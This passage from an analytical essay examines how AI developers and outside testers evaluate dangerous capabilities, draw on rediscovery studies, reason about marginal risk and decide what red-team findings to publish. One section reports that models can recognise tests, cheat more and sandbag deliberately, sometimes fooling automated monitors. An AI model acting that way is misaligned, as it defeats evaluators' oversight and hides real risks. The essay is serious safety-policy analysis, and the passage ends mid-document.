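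Novices may also get less help from a model than it could give. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often outscored novices assisted by models. Experts write most test questions in precise technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or may not recognise a bad answer. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. Test questions can also be tidier than real work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, points out that many tests use images chosen for scientific papers, which may lack the ambiguity of everyday results.

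Another popular explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, better models might not make much difference.

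But later work suggests that bad advice was a large part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as passing an early planning step in one task, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of them had gone into the laboratory with an approach that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41%. The models' advice had often misled people before they touched any equipment. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so they expect a new trial could find more uplift.

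*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) also warns biosecurity professionals against relying on attackers' inexperience to stop them. A small laboratory pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024 offers some support. It found no uplift among eight participants, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. The tasks were basic, though, and the larger trial found that novices usually failed at harder ones. The need for tacit knowledge is probably a real obstacle, but relying on it to protect people from the next generation of models would be risky.

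### What testers can miss

Testers may fail to draw out an ability that the model has. Getting the most from a model takes work on its instructions and the software tools around it, which is called elicitation. UK AISI spent two weeks on this for one leading model and raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. After release, many more people can look for improvements over many months.

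A trial can also overestimate the risk. Participants in the laboratory trial got free equipment and materials, which a real attacker would not, and used models without classifiers. One of the trial's authors, whose lessons from it were published by METR (2026), thinks nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate what would happen in the real world.

Testers can also overlook a threat. A study of novices gives little information about whether a model could help a team of scientists create a new kind of weapon. That would be much harder to study because experts are difficult to recruit, and researchers would have to define success for something nobody has done before. The study could also produce dangerous knowledge. A trial of one model also doesn't show what somebody could do with several, so Zhang and colleagues let their participants switch between models and check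 one model's answer against another's.

Some models can recognise that they are being tested. When they do, evaluators have to guess how the models would behave with real users. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in July 2026 that models were learning when evaluators were watching them, and were also starting to cheat more.

A model might do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI found that some models could do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. By late 2025, it had not detected any model intentionally sandbagging during its own testing runs. This is only moderately reassuring, because some of its detection methods became less accurate as the tasks got harder.

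### Less time and higher costs

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up and run. During that time, developers launched four new frontier models. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, so they can't wait for a trial like this before each release.

A METR author thinks money is a smaller obstacle than it looks. One leading biology test cost about $2.9 million to build, and adding another model to an existing trial is fairly cheap. He thinks the main shortage is people who can run these trials well. He proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year and using the results to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model. He admits this works only where a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which rules out models with public weights.

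Developers face similar pressure with their own studies. Because expert red-teaming and uplift trials take longer than automated tests, Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of Mythos Preview. It judged this version comparable to the final one because the two performed similarly on automated tests. That was a reasonable shortcut, but the model had reached the top of the scale on many of those tests, so the two versions could still differ a great deal in ability despite their similar scores.

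Outside testers often work under worse conditions. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some now get days with a model instead of weeks. Several may have to share one connection with capped usage, and larger tests need more and more computing power. One evaluation company was asked to build a harder cyber test around zero-days, software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. Its chief executive said that a single one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Chan thinks many of these problems arise because access is voluntary, so testers have to stay on good terms with the companies they are checking.

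### Why developers "cannot rule out" an ability

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. The decision did not mean Anthropic had shown that the model could do so.

For several years, developers could rely on easy tests. If a model knew much less than an expert, they could argue that it would not be much use to an attacker. That argument stopped working once models began to outscore experts, and no equally simple one has replaced it. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, and the results of a small trial are often consistent with both no uplift and a great deal. The school's trial with 40 pupils has the same limitation. It didn't show that the tutor helps anyone cheat, but it was too small for the school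 to promise parents that it doesn't.

It makes sense for developers to add protections before they are sure a model is dangerous. If it turns out not to be, the protections will block some harmless questions from legitimate scientists, but leaving a dangerous model unprotected could contribute to a catastrophe. METR's author adds that good safeguards take months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to prove the danger will have them too late.

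But "we cannot rule it out" is a weak standard on its own. A developer could say it about almost any capable model, and an outsider could not show that the developer was wrong. The statement is more useful if the developer also says which result would change its mind.

That has become harder as the evidence has come to depend more on judgement. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons, and applied strong protections anyway. In June, it was also uncertain whether Claude Mythos 5 had crossed a more serious threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon. Anthropic judged that it had not, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help attackers who already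 had substantial resources.

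## Would others find the same abilities anyway?

People who defend red-teaming and people who defend releasing a model both appeal to what others can do, but they mean different people. Defenders of red-teaming often say that if the developer doesn't find a dangerous ability, someone who uses the model after its release will. Defenders of release say that one more model makes no difference because rival developers and other sources can already provide the same help.

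The case for testing holds only if the ability is in the model whether or not anyone looks for it, and somebody will find it once enough people have access. The developer must also be able to use an early warning, for instance by adding a classifier. Finally, the search must not do more harm than it prevents, for example by creating an information hazard (a risk from spreading true information).

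The case for release holds only if another source already offers the same ability at about the same quality, and people who want to misuse it can get it there about as cheaply and easily. The release must also not change what other developers do next.

Suppose the school discovers that its AI tutor, unlike any other tool, can imitate a pupil's writing, including their usual spelling mistakes. The school was right to look, because pupils would probably have discovered this within a week. But it can't say that the tutor adds nothing to what pupils already have. A developer has a reason to hold back or protect a model if users are sure to find a harmful ability in it that no rival offers.

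### How much searching is enough?

Some invented numbers show why users are likely to find what testers miss. Suppose a model has a flaw that turns up, on average, once in every 10,000 hours of trying. The chance of searching for *t* hours without finding it is:

(1 − 1/10,000)ᵗ ≈ e^(−t/10,000), where e is about 2.718

A developer that tests for 1,000 hours has about a 90% chance of missing the flaw. If a thousand people each spend 100 hours trying to break the model after release, for a total of 100,000 hours, the chance that nobody finds the flaw is about 1 in 22,000.

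Finding nothing in a test is therefore only weak evidence against rare flaws. Testers would need about 30,000 hours for a 95% chance of finding a flaw that turns up once every 10,000 hours, and real tests are far shorter. A test as long as Trajectory Labs' roughly 74 hours on Fable 5.1 would miss such a flaw more than 99% of the time. It would be good evidence only against flaws that turn up at least once every 25 hours or so.

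Testing is still useful even though the developer will probably miss the flaw too, because a model is likely to have more than one. If it has 20 flaws of this kind, 1,000 hours of testing will turn up about two of them, and the developer may learn from those two what sort of protection it needs against the rest. Good testers also search faster than ordinary users. If an expert searches 20 times as fast as a typical user, 1,000 hours of expert testing will have about an 86% chance of finding any given flaw. Automated attackers also help, because they add hours of testing cheaply. The earlier testers find a flaw, the more time the developer has to build protections.

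The calculation assumes that each hour has the same chance of success whatever people tried before, which isn't true of real searches. Ten testers with the same training may all try the same ideas. If each spends 100 hours, their combined search is closer to 100 hours than 1,000, and they will miss the flaw about 99% of the time. But people also learn from attempts that nearly worked, which makes later hours more productive, and users share what they find.

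Some flaws are also harder to find than others, and a developer doesn't know in advance which kind its model has. Suppose a flaw turns up on average either once in 100 hours of searching or once in a million. After 1,000 hours without finding it, the developer can be nearly certain that it isn't the easy kind. If it is the hard kind, 100,000 hours of searching by the public would have only about a 10% chance of finding it, so the claim that users will find it anyway is much too confident. Most hours of use also do nothing to test a model's safeguards, such as an hour a pupil spends asking an AI tutor about photosynthesis.

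The rate can also change after release as people get better at eliciting a model's abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles severe risks, therefore treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Computer-security experts have argued over a similar question for years. When a government agency discovers a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about, it can keep the flaw secret and use it for spying or tell the maker, who can then fix it. Secrecy leaves everyone who runs the software exposed if somebody else finds the same flaw. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks drew attention to this danger (Herr and Schneier, 2017, *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*). How much harm secrecy does depends partly on how often two parties find the same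 flaw.

RAND got access to a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) reports that outsiders typically discovered and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in a collection like this within a year, and 0.87% within 90 days. The figure rose to 40% when all 14 years were treated as a single period. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years, though a quarter lasted no more than about 18 months.

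Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found a higher figure in *Taking Stock*. They examined 2,679 records of mostly serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. At least two parties had reported the same flaw in 12.7% of cases. The rate was 3.5% for OpenSSL, 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

The first version of their study, *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year. Critics' feedback led them to check the records by hand, and they found that Google's automated testing software had generated many of the Chrome duplicates and that others were repeat reports from one person. The first version also included a thought experiment suggesting that rediscovery of flaws kept secret by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in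 use each year. The revised version omits it.

The two research teams got different answers partly because they measured different things. Ablon and Bogart compared a private collection of flaws with those that later became public. They suggest that people who hunt for exploits privately look for different flaws and use different methods from people who intend to publish, which would make overlap rare. Herr and colleagues counted people who reported flaws to the same maker. These people may not be independent, because they can see where others are succeeding and look in the same places. But Herr's team could count a second report only if it arrived before the maker published a fix, and they think their figure is probably too low.

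Neither team could count cases where a criminal group or spy agency found a flaw and kept it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that RAND measured how often flaws become public, which isn't quite what worries critics of government secrecy.

Despite these problems, both studies suggest that someone who finds a software flaw has a good chance of being the only one to report it for a year. The claim that someone else would find it anyway is much more plausible over a decade or more.

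Dangerous abilities in AI models are probably easier to rediscover than software flaws, because a jailbreak is only one route to an ability and there may be thousands of others. Two users can get the same dangerous help with different wording. So even if two people rarely find the same jailbreak, it could still be nearly certain that many people will reach the ability behind it.

Ablon and Bogart raise one possible explanation for the low overlap in their data: software may contain so many flaws that an attacker who loses one can usually find another. If so, fixing a single flaw protects people only modestly. The overlap could also be low because flaws are so hard to find that two searchers rarely find the same one. An AI developer can get some idea of which is true of its safeguards by fixing each jailbreak and timing how long testers take to find the next. If testers keep finding new ones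 just as quickly, the developer needs protections that don't depend on recognising a particular wording.

Both studies also come from 2017, before AI models were good at finding software flaws. Herr and colleagues pointed out that attackers are more likely to use a tool if it is widely available. Attackers and defenders who run the same AI model on the same code may well find the same flaws, so rediscovery is probably more common now.

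### When another model already offers the ability

The case for release rests on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already allow:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The right quantity to consider when deciding whether to release a model is how much misuse the release would add. If a pupil can already get a finished essay from ten other websites, blocking it on an AI tutor won't prevent much cheating. But nobody can observe what happens both with and without the release, so developers have to estimate the difference by comparing models.

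A company that says its model adds little to existing risks may be right, but often nobody has checked. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that most research did not evaluate the marginal risk of open models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reported that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and rival models.

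Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it compared them with other available models, including the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes the comparison. Because OpenAI couldn't withdraw the models after release, it gave more weight than before to what they would add to what was already available.

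The larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). DeepSeek's and Kimi's models performed comparably, but OpenAI's researchers still concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities. Even when two models score alike, one may be cheaper to run, easier to adapt, or better at a step the test doesn't cover.

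Newer data show how much more permissive some open-weight models are than closed ones. In September 2026 Scale, which sells red-teaming, gave six models 1,849 cyber misuse prompts. Another AI model judged whether each answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model gave such an answer to 44% of the prompts. The rate was under 16% for every closed frontier model tested, and under 1% for the two with the lowest rates.

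A port scanner is a tool that finds open connections on a network. Oathout and colleagues argue that a frontier model protects no one by refusing to explain how one works, because the developer who asked loses help and an attacker will turn to a more permissive model. They are surely right about basic knowledge like this, which is widely available and which defenders also need.

The argument is much weaker for the most dangerous abilities. The 44% figure measures how often a model gave a harmful answer, but not how good its answers were compared with what a frontier model could produce without safeguards. A permissive model that can only explain an attack is a poor substitute for one that can carry it out. Scale also sent only single prompts, so its figures don't measure what an attacker could get from any of these models over a long conversation.

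Attackers don't seem to treat models as interchangeable either. Oathout and colleagues recall that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool to attack roughly thirty organisations, an operation Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. Capable open-weight models were already free to download, but the group used a company's closed product, evidently thinking it was worth the risk that the company would notice. It may have had several reasons for that choice.

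Developers should also compare a new model with the help people can actually get from existing models, given their safeguards, rather than with everything those models are able to do. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter measures for those well below it. This would save effort, but if closed models refuse nearly all requests for some kind of help, an open-weight model a year behind them could still be the first to offer it freely.

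According to the same framework, a comparison on release day also can't show how much harm a model will do later. People may adapt an open-weight model or build better software around it.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Even if a rival would provide the same ability, that may not excuse the developer who provides it first. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He began with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research but says, correctly, that somebody else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover thought that anyone who accepts this excuse will struggle to find a wrong act it doesn't cover, because somebody else will always be willing to do even a hired killer's job.

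Glover separated acts that make a very small difference from acts that make none. To show that small differences count, he imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each take one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. They begin to have moral doubts, so on the next raid each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit decides that he has harmed no one, although all hundred villagers go without lunch.

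Glover concluded that when harm is a matter of degree, we should count each act as causing a fraction of the total harm, even if nobody could detect its effect. He called this the principle of divisibility. By this principle, if ten AI releases each make an attack slightly easier and together make it much easier, each developer is responsible for part of the total effect.

*Making No Difference* (2019), a set of notes from an ethics course, records a student's objection to this. Everyone in Los Angeles contributes to its polluted air, but each person's share is so small that it hardly shows anyone has done wrong. The objection is good when millions of people are involved, but it is less persuasive for frontier AI, where a handful of companies make most of the difference.

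The weapons scientist is a harder case because he seems to make no difference. Glover thought that asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help much here. If we describe the act fully, as taking a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, everyone doing it would still change nothing. Glover was also suspicious of refusing the job simply to keep one's own hands clean, since other people may suffer as a result.

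Glover found side effects a more promising consideration. A scientist who turns down the weapons job can do more useful research. His refusal may make weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover admitted that these effects won't always settle the matter, because an unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good than harm by accepting.

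A leading AI company can't easily claim to be in that position. Glover noted that a refusal could matter a great deal if it came from somebody as prominent as Bertrand Russell, and frontier developers are prominent too. Rivals also rarely replace them exactly. A rival might release a similar model with stronger safeguards, or release it six months later, which would give defenders time to prepare. The excuse that someone else will do it is much stronger when a rival would do the same thing almost immediately.

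### When each release excuses the next

Glover also described spirals, in which the number of people who do something affects whether others do it. When people stop buying a currency, others lose confidence in it, so still fewer buy it. AI releases could follow a similar pattern. Each developer compares its model with the latest rival, finds that its own adds little, and releases it. The next developer then uses that model as its baseline.

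Suppose that 10% of novices could complete a harmful task before any of these models existed, and that each new model adds two percentage points. After ten releases, the success rate has tripled to 30%, even though each developer can truthfully say that its own model added only two points.

Real abilities have grown much faster than this. Oathout and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute tests in which models completed 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later. A developer that compared its model only with the previous one could easily have missed how far the field had advanced.

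A fixed baseline avoids the problem. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A rival's 2025 model therefore can't make that help look smaller. But OpenAI uses a moving baseline to decide whether its safeguards are good enough, because it also considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds.

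If another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability, OpenAI's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards, the framework also lets OpenAI reduce the safeguards it requires in that area. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. Finally, it must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. OpenAI says this condition is meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

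Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. But the clause would not apply if the rival had comparable safeguards.

There is a reasonable case for the clause. If attackers can get an ability elsewhere without safeguards, strict limits on OpenAI's model may do little except hinder legitimate users. Public acknowledgement would also let outsiders challenge the decision, which they couldn't do if a company quietly relaxed its rules.

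But the conditions may not prevent a race to the bottom. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI's scored 8, and a careless rival released a dangerous model whose safeguards scored 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the rival. Any other company with the same rule could do the same, so the least careful developer would lower the standard for everyone. The condition on overall risk is supposed to stop this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. The condition also becomes easier to meet as the baseline risk rises, because each further relaxation seems to add less.

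If rivals skip red-teaming, that can also be a reason for a developer to do more of it. In 2023 Anthropic expected that some developers might release models without this kind of red-teaming, and concluded that others should prepare for this and share protections with responsible companies. If dangerous help is about to become freely available, governments and potential victims need to know, and a developer that has tested its own models can warn them.

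Companies also don't always respond to competition by speeding up. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and its agents had recently attacked Hugging Face. The company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework, so the clause on rivals may change.

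## When is it right to draw out a dangerous ability, and who should be told?

Testers have to try to make a model help with a serious harm to find out whether it can, and if they succeed they have created something dangerous. Suppose a school asks a teacher to get its AI tutor to write an essay. When she succeeds, she has created a prompt that works, a folder of finished essays and a copy of the tutor that no longer refuses, any of which would help a pupil cheat.

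Testing for dangerous abilities leaves developers with material that could itself be misused. The records of a successful test contain the dangerous answers. A set of test questions about weapons shows which problems experts think matter most, and the marking scheme may contain the solutions. A helpful-only model, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, is more valuable to a thief than the released one. Testers are sometimes right that somebody else would find the ability if they didn't, but they still have to decide how far to go and whom to tell.

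### The bird flu dispute

Biologists argued about this publicly in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. Until then, scientists did not know whether H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals this way. The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

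The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review them. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, the review took the board and its advisers five and a half weeks, with hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. In November the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that could help somebody recreate the virus.

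CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reported that one of the research teams disagreed with the recommendation and that *Nature*'s editor insisted public health depended on the full details of flu research. The virologist Vincent Racaniello, quoted in Zimmer's *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill* (2011), argued that the best experiments often come from unknown scientists who take a fresh interest in a problem. A list of approved readers would probably leave such scientists out.

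In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and changed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some corrections. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone misuse the work in the near term, might improve flu monitoring in animals and people, and would support the international cooperation needed to prepare for a pandemic. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would help an attacker immediately and directly, and they doubted that existing monitoring was good enough to make much use of the findings.

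They did agree that the argument had come too late. The board said scientists and their funders should identify such problems early in the research, and certainly before a paper is ready to publish.

American policy has moved slowly in that direction. A 2024 policy would have combined oversight of two kinds of risky research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before it was due to take effect in May 2025, the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. They released the new policy on 28 July 2026, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), almost eleven months late.

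The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that makes a pathogen more dangerous in certain ways. If a project might have that result, the scientist and a committee at their institution must weigh its risks and benefits and write a plan for reducing the risks. An independent body reviews the project before the government funds it. A scientist whose work unexpectedly makes a pathogen more dangerous in one of these ways must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

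### How far the comparison goes

Red-teamers face much the same choice as the flu researchers. They produce knowledge that could help both defenders and attackers, and experts may disagree about how much it would help each side. They are also better off settling the rules before they start.

But red-teaming is easier to justify than making a flu strain that spreads more easily, in two respects. An accident in the laboratory could start an outbreak even if nobody publishes the research, whereas a model's answer about a virus can't cause harm unless somebody acts on it. The model also had the ability before anyone tested it, while the altered viruses did not exist until scientists made them.

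Withholding details also does less harm in red-teaming than in flu research. Laboratories around the world watch for new kinds of flu, so keeping information from them could have hindered their work. When testers find a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, the company best placed to deal with it already has the details.

However, a thief can copy a file far more easily than a virus sample, and a stolen helpful-only model could be on thousands of computers within days. Because the developer plans to sell the model, the public has another reason to want evidence that it is safe.

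Red-teamers face less oversight, too. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern, and its ban applies only to federal funding. An AI company that pays for its own tests can therefore draw out a model's biological ability without this kind of approval. The policy calls for officials to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, so this gap in oversight may be temporary.

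### A drug company that stopped early

In 2020 the organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for new drugs, to talk about how people might misuse such software. To find out, its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, tested their software. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 substances, including a known nerve agent and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

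Both men were uncomfortable and wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical boundary by running the program. They did not narrow down the list, and they did not make or test any of the substances. Ekins explains in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* that finding a real nerve agent among the results was enough to make their point, so they stopped there. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe agreed, telling Scientific American that once they had shown there was a potential threat, "their obligation was not to push it any further."

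They then had to decide what to publish. Urbina, Ekins and two specialists in dual-use research wrote a commentary, which *Science* turned down. A second journal published it in 2022 after several rounds of review. The editors and reviewers asked the team to remove many details, even though the data and software were widely available. Ekins found it hard to be careful without becoming too vague. The team also briefed the White House's science office and refused to share the molecules with people who emailed asking for them.

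Some experts were unimpressed. Biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley pointed out that past weapons programmes had often failed to turn theory into practice, and thought new rules could be premature. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the threat an "unreasonable spectre" and said the world already has enough chemical weapons.

To answer Ben Ouagrham-Gormley fully, the team would have had to do what it had rightly refused to do. Its evidence showed that the problem deserved attention, but not how serious it was. AI red-teamers must accept a similar trade-off, because stopping earlier creates less danger but makes their results easier for sceptics to dismiss.

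### Conditions for going ahead

A test that draws out a dangerous ability is easiest to defend if a decision depends on the result. If a company will do the same thing whatever the result, it takes the risk for very little benefit. Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI warn that testing a model without its safeguards can produce information nobody can act on, because the model or its safeguards later change.

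Testers should also draw out a dangerous ability only if there is no safer way to learn what they need to know. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* asks scientists to consider whether another approach could bring similar benefits with less risk. A red-teamer might instead test the model on a harmless task that requires the same skills.

If the test goes ahead, very few people should have access to the unprotected model. Anthropic removed Claude's safeguards for its 2025 trial of weapons planning, and defended this as important "in limited cases", for people it trusted. The testers must also keep the results secure. In 2023 the company said that such red-teaming requires trusted partners and strong information security. The developer should be ready to use what it learns to build protections, since that is the main reason for taking the risk.

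Suppose a company plans to release a model in a month. The model gets nearly everything right on ordinary biology tests, so those tests can't show how much it would help a novice. The company has built a strict classifier, which would also block some legitimate scientists, and will switch it on if experts find that the model could guide a beginner through a dangerous project. Three vetted specialists test a helpful-only version on computers with no internet connection. They stop when they have seen enough to decide, and the company locks away the records. This test meets all the conditions, and it would be worse to release the model without knowing whether it could give a beginner that help.

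Suppose a university group wants to show that a two-year-old open-weight model is dangerous. Thousands of people have downloaded the model, and nobody can withdraw it. The group asks 20 students to get the most alarming answers they can, stores the answers in a shared folder and plans to publish the most striking ones in a paper. No decision depends on the result, and it will not lead to any protection. The group may well be right about the model, and a government might want to know, but two specialists could probably confirm the danger with safer questions and tell officials privately.

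Real cases can be harder to judge, partly because developers now add protections before they are sure they need them. If a company will apply its strongest safeguards whatever the experts find, it has less reason to ask them to draw out a dangerous ability. It may still need to decide whether, for example, vetted customers can have a version with looser protections, but it should be able to name that decision before the test begins.

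### What makes a true statement dangerous?

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined several terms that are useful for deciding what to withhold. He distinguishes the risk of spreading specific data, such as a weapon's blueprint, from the risk of spreading a general idea. Sometimes just learning that something is possible encourages people to try it. He also describes an "attention hazard", which arises when somebody points out an especially harmful possibility, even if the facts are already public. An attacker has many options, and experts who discuss which one worries them most help the attacker narrow them down.

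Red-teaming can create all three. The record of a successful test contains dangerous data. People who hear that a model completed a harmful task learn that the task can be done. And a company that names the area of biology where its model is strongest may show an attacker where to begin, which is a good reason for Anthropic's 2023 decision not to name such areas.

Secrecy can also attract attention. If a headteacher announces that pupils must never use a certain phrase with the AI tutor, most of them will soon try it. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. A developer may draw similar attention to a finding by announcing that it is too dangerous to describe.

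Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, because the benefits of information are so large. He also warned that "secrecy breeds corruption" and that restrictions on information have often served special interests.

### When anyone can publish

Even people who all mean well can publish too much if each can decide alone. Suppose several teachers discover the wording that makes the AI tutor write essays, and each considers posting it on a teachers' forum so that other schools can guard against it. This would do more harm than good, because pupils read the forum too. Most of the teachers realise this, but one underestimates the danger and posts it, so the most optimistic teacher decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's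 curse.

They illustrate it with a simple model. Each person estimates the value of publishing, and the estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If each person independently has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking that publication would do good, the chance that at least one of *N* people publishes is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of making the mistake. With four people, the chance that somebody publishes is about 50%, and with ten it is about 82%, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased.

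Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. They could discuss the question and decide together, although this may not be possible if they don't know who else has the information, or if sharing it is itself dangerous. Otherwise, each could demand stronger reasons before publishing. In one version of the model, if only one person could publish, they should do so if they estimate the value of publishing to be above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 if two people could publish, and to about 1 if four could.

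This advice has critics. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting without everyone's consent, and points out that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop somebody else. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that groups whose members can act alone don't always have this problem, because people who allow for their own mistakes can largely avoid it. Bostrom and colleagues accept that sufficiently rational people could do this without even talking to each other, though that seems a lot to expect of a researcher excited by a new finding.

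The same effect can also cause too much secrecy. If any one of four people can block a publication whose true value is +1, at least one of them will wrongly do so about half the time. Once a model is public, anyone who finds a jailbreak can post it, so the main danger is that too much comes out. Before release, testers often work under non-disclosure agreements, and a finding may have to get past the evaluator, the developer's lawyers and perhaps a government agency, so the most cautious of them can decide for everyone. A publication rule that testers and developers agree on before anyone knows the results would help with both problems.

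### What the public needs to know

Most of the information people need to judge a company's claims would be of little use to an attacker. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose which versions of a model they tested and when, what kinds of harm they looked for, what assumptions they made, and what backgrounds the testers had. The number of hours and participants would also help readers judge a result. In 2025, Anthropic supported a norm that developers publish the results of their tests for dangerous abilities.

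Readers of a summary still have to trust whoever wrote it. After its 2023 biology project, Anthropic compromised by publishing its general conclusions and privately briefing governments and other companies. It also began a pilot scheme for reporting such risks privately and called for new, impartial organisations to carry out national-security tests. The briefings reached the people best able to respond, but ordinary scientists could not check the work.

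Microsoft researchers faced this difficulty when they studied the risks of AI-assisted protein design. They waited until fixes were in place, then spent weeks discussing with government agencies and biosecurity experts how to share their findings safely. *Science* rejected their first submission because it was too vague for others to reproduce, according to The Tech (2025).

They eventually sorted their data and code by hazard. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that researchers can apply for access through a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. Applicants give their name, employer and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides. In 2012, NSABB had described a critical need for a way to share sensitive research with people who had a legitimate reason to see it. Racaniello's unknown scientist might still struggle to get approval,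 but could at least apply. Red-teaming records could go through a similar process, preferably one that the developer doesn't run.

### Nuclear secrets

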